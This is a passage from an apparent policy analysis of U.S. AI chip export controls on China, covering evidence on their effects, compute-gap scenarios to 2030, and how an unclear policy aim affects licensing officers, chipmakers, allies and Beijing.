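The main weakness is how Jin and colleagues separated Chinese programmers from American ones. They didn't know where each programmer was, so they counted activity up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub's public records use Universal Time, in which hour 17 is around midday in New York. If they didn't convert those times, their Chinese group also includes Europe's working day and much of the American East Coast's morning, and some of the extra copying may have come from programmers in those places.

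Other events could also explain part of the rise. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, within five weeks of that month's chip rule, and a popular new model leads people to copy language-model projects regardless of U.S. policy. The CHIPS Act is mainly a subsidy law, so it's a poor test of what happens when China loses access to chips.

Jin and colleagues also found that, relative to American researchers, Chinese researchers published more after October 2022 on efficiency topics such as compressing models and running them on small devices. They measured the difference in the number of contributions to papers, not efficiency's share of all AI research. China's total output of AI papers was also growing, which would have raised this number even if researchers' priorities had not changed.

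The study by Jin and colleagues offers at best suggestive evidence of cause, and they describe their finding as an association. They also note that Beijing was promoting open source before the chip controls. The controls probably strengthened an existing policy.

Whatever its cause, the turn to open weights has made Chinese models widely used. Alibaba's Qwen had passed a billion downloads by March 2026, according to Technically, and was the basis for 70% of the models that developers made from existing ones between late 2023 and that month. The Lowy Institute found that Chinese models made up 78% of downloads of American and Chinese open-weight models in the third quarter of 2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is 177 days behind the frontier by Raschka's measure, about three months further behind than Kimi.

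This is almost the opposite of what officials hoped for when they spoke of the world's AI running on American technology. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge a group of advanced democracies dominant in chips and cloud computing but only at parity with China in models. A company in Jakarta may run a Chinese model on American chips, which gives the U.S. government influence over its hardware and Chinese companies influence over its software. SANA, citing Reuters, reports that the Trump administration is considering making American companies disclose when they use Chinese models.

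### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group estimated in December how far American policy could still change the compute gap. In its first scenario, Trump takes a transactional approach and steers Chinese companies that want to rent American chips towards the big American cloud providers. The gap peaks at sevenfold in 2027, then falls to fivefold by 2030, or to threefold if China succeeds in expanding its own chip production.

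In the second scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls strictly. They restrict remote access, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. This widens the 2027 gap from six times to 12 times. By 2030 the gap reaches 17 times if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to five times if production grows quickly.

The doubling looks about right. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented and smuggled chips provide 45% of China's compute. If so, losing them all would widen a sixfold gap to 11-fold, and ending H200 sales would widen it a little more. By the earlier formula, doubling the gap adds about three months to China's lag at 13-fold annual growth, and six months at fourfold growth.

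The table converts each of Rhodium Group's figures at 13-fold growth, before any allowance for distillation.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, slow growth in Chinese chips | 2030, fast growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times (9 months) | 5 times (7.5 months) | 3 times (5 months) |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (11.5 months) | 17 times (13 months) | 5 times (7.5 months) |

In these figures, China's chip production matters about as much as American policy. Strict enforcement adds about six months to the U.S. lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, and about two and a half months if it grows quickly.

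Rhodium Group expects something between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence inside the White House will keep Washington from committing to either. It thinks both policies require Washington to stop chip smuggling and unregulated chip rental first. Washington can't sell access on its own terms to companies that can get the same chips elsewhere.

### Did the controls backfire?

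Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) that the controls have reshaped Chinese AI. He says the push for self-reliance that opponents of the controls feared is already under way, and that Huawei is gaining most from it. Five years ago, Chinese developers overwhelmingly used American technology, and now many of them design products for Chinese chips.

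Castro accepts that the controls delayed Chinese projects and forced companies to use worse chips, but argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success", because a self-sufficient China will be a stronger competitor later. He and the supporters of the controls mostly agree that China has lost time, but disagree about what it will gain in return.

Market share is poor evidence of that gain. Suppose China buys 900,000 foreign AI chips a year and makes 100,000, so its own chipmakers have 10% of the market. If Washington cuts the imports to 100,000 and Chinese output stays the same, the domestic share rises to 50%, but China gets only a fifth as many chips. Huawei has increased its output, so the loss of imports doesn't fully explain its growing share. But to know whether China is getting stronger, we need to look at how many chips it makes and how good they are.

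Huawei's chips were still falling further behind Nvidia's in quality this year. David Feith, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, says that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He gives the controls much of the credit. Memory is also a problem. CXMT has begun making a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, Hindustan Times reports. Huawei also had no customers abroad when Miller wrote in 2025. He found only one deal, for 3,000 chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government retracted.

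Suppose Castro is right that strict enforcement makes Chinese chip production grow quickly instead of slowly. In Rhodium Group's figures, the compute gap in 2030 is then fivefold under strict enforcement, the same as under the transactional policy with slow growth. The United States would be no worse off in 2030 under strict enforcement, and would have had a larger lead in the meantime. The controls would backfire by 2030 only if they sped up Chinese chipmaking by more than the difference between Rhodium Group's slow and fast cases.

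After 2030 his argument gets stronger, because factories and skills outlast a delay. In a CSIS report, *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) takes a middle position. He concludes that export controls can delay China's technological progress but can't secure lasting American leadership, and he wants targeted restrictions together with sustained investment in American innovation. Wessner's position fits the record better than Castro's, because China is behind where it would otherwise have been and more determined to do without American suppliers.

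Castro is right about dependence. If the aim was to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips, the controls have worked against it, though Beijing's own restrictions on the H200 suggest that allowing sales wouldn't have kept them dependent for long either.

### Which aim does the record fit best?

The record best fits the view that the controls slowed Chinese AI. This conclusion is fairly firm for chipmaking, where China was free to expand production of older chips and did so very quickly, but more tentative for the quality of Chinese models, where the delay appears to be months.

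We can roughly calculate how much of the lag the controls cause. The earlier estimate put the lag at about 13 months based on compute alone, with perhaps half of that due to the controls, and at about 6.5 months after distillation. If distillation halves any lag, the controls add about three months. If it always saves 6.5 months, Chinese labs would have caught up without the controls, so the controls account for the whole remaining lag. The true figure is probably closer to three months, because Chinese labs have less money and fewer people and would trail even without the controls.

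This estimate could change quickly. Until November 2026, Chinese labs could rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy, so their models were a weak test of the effects of a compute shortage. If Moonshot releases Kimi K4 in January after all, the case that the controls slowed Chinese AI will look weaker. If K4 arrives mid-year, it will still be unclear how much of the delay came from BIS's rule and how much from Anthropic's and OpenAI's defences against distillation.

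## Does it matter that the aim is unclear?

Delaying Chinese AI by a few months would satisfy an official who wants to slow China but not one who wants to cap its capability. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) asks whether Washington wants to slow China, compete alongside it or make the United States resilient whatever China does. In her view, the White House assumes that it can only shape China's rise, while Congress still believes it can deny China the technology. The aim matters to anyone who must apply the controls, comply with them or respond to them.

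### Licensing officers

Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the U.S. government was willing to let ByteDance buy H200s, but Nvidia wouldn't accept a condition on customer checks meant to keep the chips from China's military. An officer should have softened the condition if the main aim was to keep ByteDance on American chips, but let the sale collapse if it was to limit the military risk. BIS hadn't said which aim came first, so the officer could only guess what superiors wanted.

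In practice, superiors made many of these decisions themselves. *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg investigation reprinted by Transport Topics, reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, insisted on being able to veto nearly every licence, although the bureau handles more than a hundred a day. He told companies with stuck applications to call him. Staff also complained of unclear directions and of decisions reversed during trade talks.

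License applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter from Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The unclear aim is at most part of the reason, because nearly a fifth of BIS's rulemaking and licensing staff had left and the government had shut down for 43 days. A clearer aim would still have helped the remaining officers with hard cases.

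### Chipmakers

After Gina Raimondo's remark about frontier models, The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls*, subtitled "Moving the Goalposts", asked "what, exactly, is the current goal" of the controls.

Nvidia's H20 is the best example. The company designed it to meet the 2023 limits on arithmetic speed, when officials were talking mainly about training. Triolo recounts in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that officials later realised the chip was ideal for running models. In April 2025 they required a licence for it, which cost Nvidia billions of dollars. If BIS had said in 2023 that it also wanted to limit how much AI China could run, the limit might still have moved, but Nvidia would have known that a chip with fast memory was a risky product.

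BIS imposed the H20 requirement without publishing a general rule. It used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey for the US-China Business Council, a trade group whose members want to sell to China. Of the 21 companies that answered, eight (38%) complained of non-standard tools like these letters and ten (48%) of unclear policy interpretations. Respondents included energy and healthcare firms, so the survey shows that the complaint exists well beyond Nvidia but can't show how common it is among chipmakers.

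Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, wants clearer definitions. He points out that in 2022 BIS treated 14- and 16-nanometre chips as advanced when leading manufacturers were already making 7- and 5-nanometre ones. He proposes a standing panel of industry experts, regular reviews of the thresholds and a definition of "advanced" that changes as the industry progresses. For chip manufacturing, he suggests that the definition start at 3 or 2 nanometres.

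This would make the rules more predictable, but BIS would have to choose an aim before it could write the definition. A threshold that rises with each generation would bring back the sliding scale, which suits a relative cap but not an absolute cap or the largest possible lead. Triolo's proposal is therefore partly an argument for a particular aim, and he says openly that he wants Washington to give up the absolute lead.

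### Allies

The Dutch government formally rejected the Match Act in November 2026, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The bill would give allies eight months to stop selling China most of the chipmaking machines it can still buy, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. China provided 19% of revenue at the Dutch toolmaker ASML in the first nine months of the year, and a larger share at Japan's Tokyo Electron.

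Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, objected that the United States was still allowing sales of some advanced AI chips to China while demanding tighter controls from its allies. "That doesn't add up," he said, as quoted in Global Times' *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*.

Letting China buy finished chips but not the machines to make its own is consistent if the aim is to keep China dependent. That should worry the Dutch more than an inconsistency would. The Netherlands would benefit from slowing Chinese military AI, so it has some reason to share the cost if that is Washington's aim. But if Washington wants to keep Chinese companies buying from Nvidia, ASML would be giving up customers partly to protect an American company's market. Sjoerdsma can't judge whether losing those customers is justified until he knows which aim he is being asked to support. Washington may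 not have a single answer, since the bill comes from Congress and the H200 sales come from the White House.

South Korea has a related problem. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China and need American permission to equip their factories there. Triolo writes that Washington gave them another temporary arrangement in January 2026. To let them expand, Washington would have to license tools far more advanced than those it allows Chinese memory makers. Such licences would ease a worldwide memory shortage but add to the chipmaking capacity inside China. Samsung has to plan factories that will run for many years, while officials renew its permissions for short periods.

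Chatham House calls recent U.S. policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says this makes planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. But it assumes the controls are meant to slow Chinese AI, and mainly criticizes how Washington pursues that aim. Allies would still struggle to plan if Washington announced a clear aim but kept changing how it pursued it.

### Beijing

On 17 November 2026, the day after BIS announced the rule on remote access, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The ministry would probably say this about any control, so the statement is weak evidence that a clearer aim would change minds in Beijing.

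Triolo gives a better reason to think that the unclear aim might matter. China plans to spread AI through 90% of its economy by 2030, so a broad limit on chips looks to Beijing like an attempt to slow economic growth. He argues that this strengthens Chinese officials who want to cut ties with the United States, and that a narrower definition of security could make China more willing to discuss AI governance. He may be right, but American officials would have to narrow the controls as well as their stated purpose, because BIS gave a military purpose in 2022 and still refused nearly every Chinese buyer.

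Chinese companies also have reason to expect that any loosening will be temporary. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute wrote in The Washington Times (2026) in March that this helped explain their lack of enthusiasm for the H200, because they had learned that Washington could cut off access abruptly. The companies' large orders suggest that he overstated their reluctance, but he was right about the risk. A Chinese analyst told Global Times that when Nvidia stopped its shipments in November, companies that had planned to run models on H200s had to revise their plans.

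The unclear aim damages the policy of keeping China dependent on American chips far more than it damages the other policies. A Chinese buyer who expects to lose access will buy American chips now and keep paying Huawei to develop a replacement. An official who only wants to slow China can accept that more easily, at least for a few years.

### Judging whether it worked

Defence24's *Why have US chip export controls failed?* assumes that the United States wanted to stop Chinese AI from matching American AI, and concludes that it failed because the models are now nearly level. *The Jensen Huang Panic*, by an American columnist in Hindustan Times, concludes that the government has "fairly successfully held back cutting-edge AI chips from China". Both verdicts could rest on the same facts, because the first article judges whether the controls capped Chinese models and the second judges whether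 they limited China's access to chips.

Congress has been trying for almost three years to get an official assessment of whether the chip controls are effective. Senators Romney and Hassan (2024) requested one in January 2024 from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. That December, GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) instead described how Commerce had made the rules and helped companies comply with them.

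In April 2026 two congressmen introduced the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, which would require the State Department's intelligence bureau to list every chip control on China and report "the intended goal or stated purpose" each one had when the government imposed it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to Rep. Greg Stanton's office (*Stanton Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*).

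The bill would have the bureau judge each control by its stated security objective. For the 2022 rule, that means asking whether it has weakened the Chinese military's AI. If officials privately wanted to slow China's whole AI industry, the rule could fail that test and still have done what they hoped. The bill would also require figures on how the controls affect Chinese computing capacity and American sales, which readers could weigh against whatever aim they think is right. Triolo says nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before the 2022 controls.

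### Is vagueness useful?

A vague aim can let people with conflicting goals support the same policy. Nobody seems to have publicly defended chip policy on this ground, but one could point to the H200 rule, which gave security officials a ban on military users, Nvidia permission to sell, and the Treasury a share of the money. If BIS had announced that security always came first, Nvidia would have had less reason to support the rule, and if it had put sales first, the security officials would have fought it. The agreement had broken down by November 2026, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was publicly blaming Commerce for going easy on Megaspeed.

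The argument for keeping room to bargain has more open defenders. Bessent called the H20 a negotiating chip. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the duties of Kessler's post during Trump's first term, praised Kessler's use of confidential, case-by-case conditions for chip sales to the Gulf. She said "there's a time for everything" and that larger geopolitical issues were framing the relationship with China. A negotiator does better if the other side can't tell which controls Washington would give up, but the negotiator has to know. The government could give its licensing officers a confidential order of priorities without revealing it to Beijing, so the need for bargaining room justifies secrecy but doesn't justify leaving the officers to guess.

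Keeping the aim secret also has a drawback. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Washington used to reject Chinese efforts to negotiate over export controls. Once Washington has traded one control away, Beijing has a reason to retaliate against the next in the hope of another trade.

Kessler defends the H200 rule by arguing that controls should change as technology does. This is true of thresholds, because an official who wants to keep China 18 months behind has to keep changing which chips it may buy. New facts can also justify a new aim. If AI begins to improve itself, an official who was content with a relative cap might reasonably decide to seek the longest possible delay. Companies and allies could follow either change if officials explained it, so the need to adapt is not a good reason to leave the aim unstated.

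Officials may also have good reason not to announce what they want. The 2018 Act doesn't authorise controls meant simply to hold back a rival's economy, so admitting to that aim would invite lawsuits as well as Chinese retaliation. Admitting to a revenue aim would be just as awkward because, as the Congressional Research Service points out, the law forbids BIS to charge fees for issuing export licences and the Constitution bans export taxes. These limits explain why officials would keep quiet about such aims, but they are hardly a reason for the public to accept those aims, since Congress limited the purposes of export controls so that officials would have to stay within them.

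### Four explanations

The record of tightening and loosening could have come about in at least four ways.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| A deliberate mixed strategy | A plan that predates the decisions and ranks the aims, with limits on sales and rentals that fit together |
| A change of aim between administrations | A lasting break in January 2025, with steady policy on each side of it |
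| Rivalry within one administration | Policy that shifts when another department takes charge, though little about China or AI has changed |
| Decisions driven by deals | Controls that loosen when Beijing offers something and tighten when talks fail |

The columnist in Hindustan Times argues that the strategy was deliberate. He says letting Chinese developers use chips in offshore data centres "was a policy—an exercise in trade-offs" that drew their business away from Chinese chipmakers and gave Washington a chance to watch the data going in and out. But in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation says the Commerce Department considered regulating rented computing power as early as the mid-2000s, until its lawyers decided it lacked the authority. This is further evidence that BIS left the gap open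 for legal reasons. The timing of the H200 decision is also evidence against a careful plan, because BIS published the conditions five weeks after Trump announced the sales.

A change of administration explains more. Biden's officials wanted the largest possible lead, while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, questioned the logic of keeping an absolute lead. But the change can't explain why Trump's administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, promised licences for it in July, allowed the H200 in December and restricted remote access 11 months later. The clearest change in January 2025 may have been in what Washington was willing to trade, and a president who bargains with controls will both tighten and loosen them.

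Rivalry is the best explanation of the November rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote for Commerce to issue. Fedasiuk says several departments felt newly able to limit China's access to technology after the Jensen Huang affair. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China in Biden's National Security Council, thinks the affair drove the rule. Both accounts are consistent with rivalry, since a scandal at Nvidia would weaken the officials who had defended its sales. Triolo sees an earlier sign of conflict in the H200 rule. He reads its conditions as an attempt to prevent sales that Trump wanted. If so, they failed, since BIS had approved almost 880,000 chips by May.

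Bargaining for deals is the aim that best fits the events of 2025. The U.S. traded H20s for magnets. That autumn, BIS extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, and within days China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, partly justifying them by the extension. Both sides then backed down in the October truce. But if the U.S. government were thinking only of its next deal, it probably would not have announced the November 2026 rule days before a summit, or kept it after Beijing threatened countermeasures, unless it meant to trade the rule away later.

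The truce expires in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. BIS stops taking comments on the rule the same month. If BIS weakens the rule as part of an extension, the deals explanation will look stronger. If the truce is extended without changes to the rule, but approvals rise once Commerce regains control of the policy, rivalry will be the better explanation.
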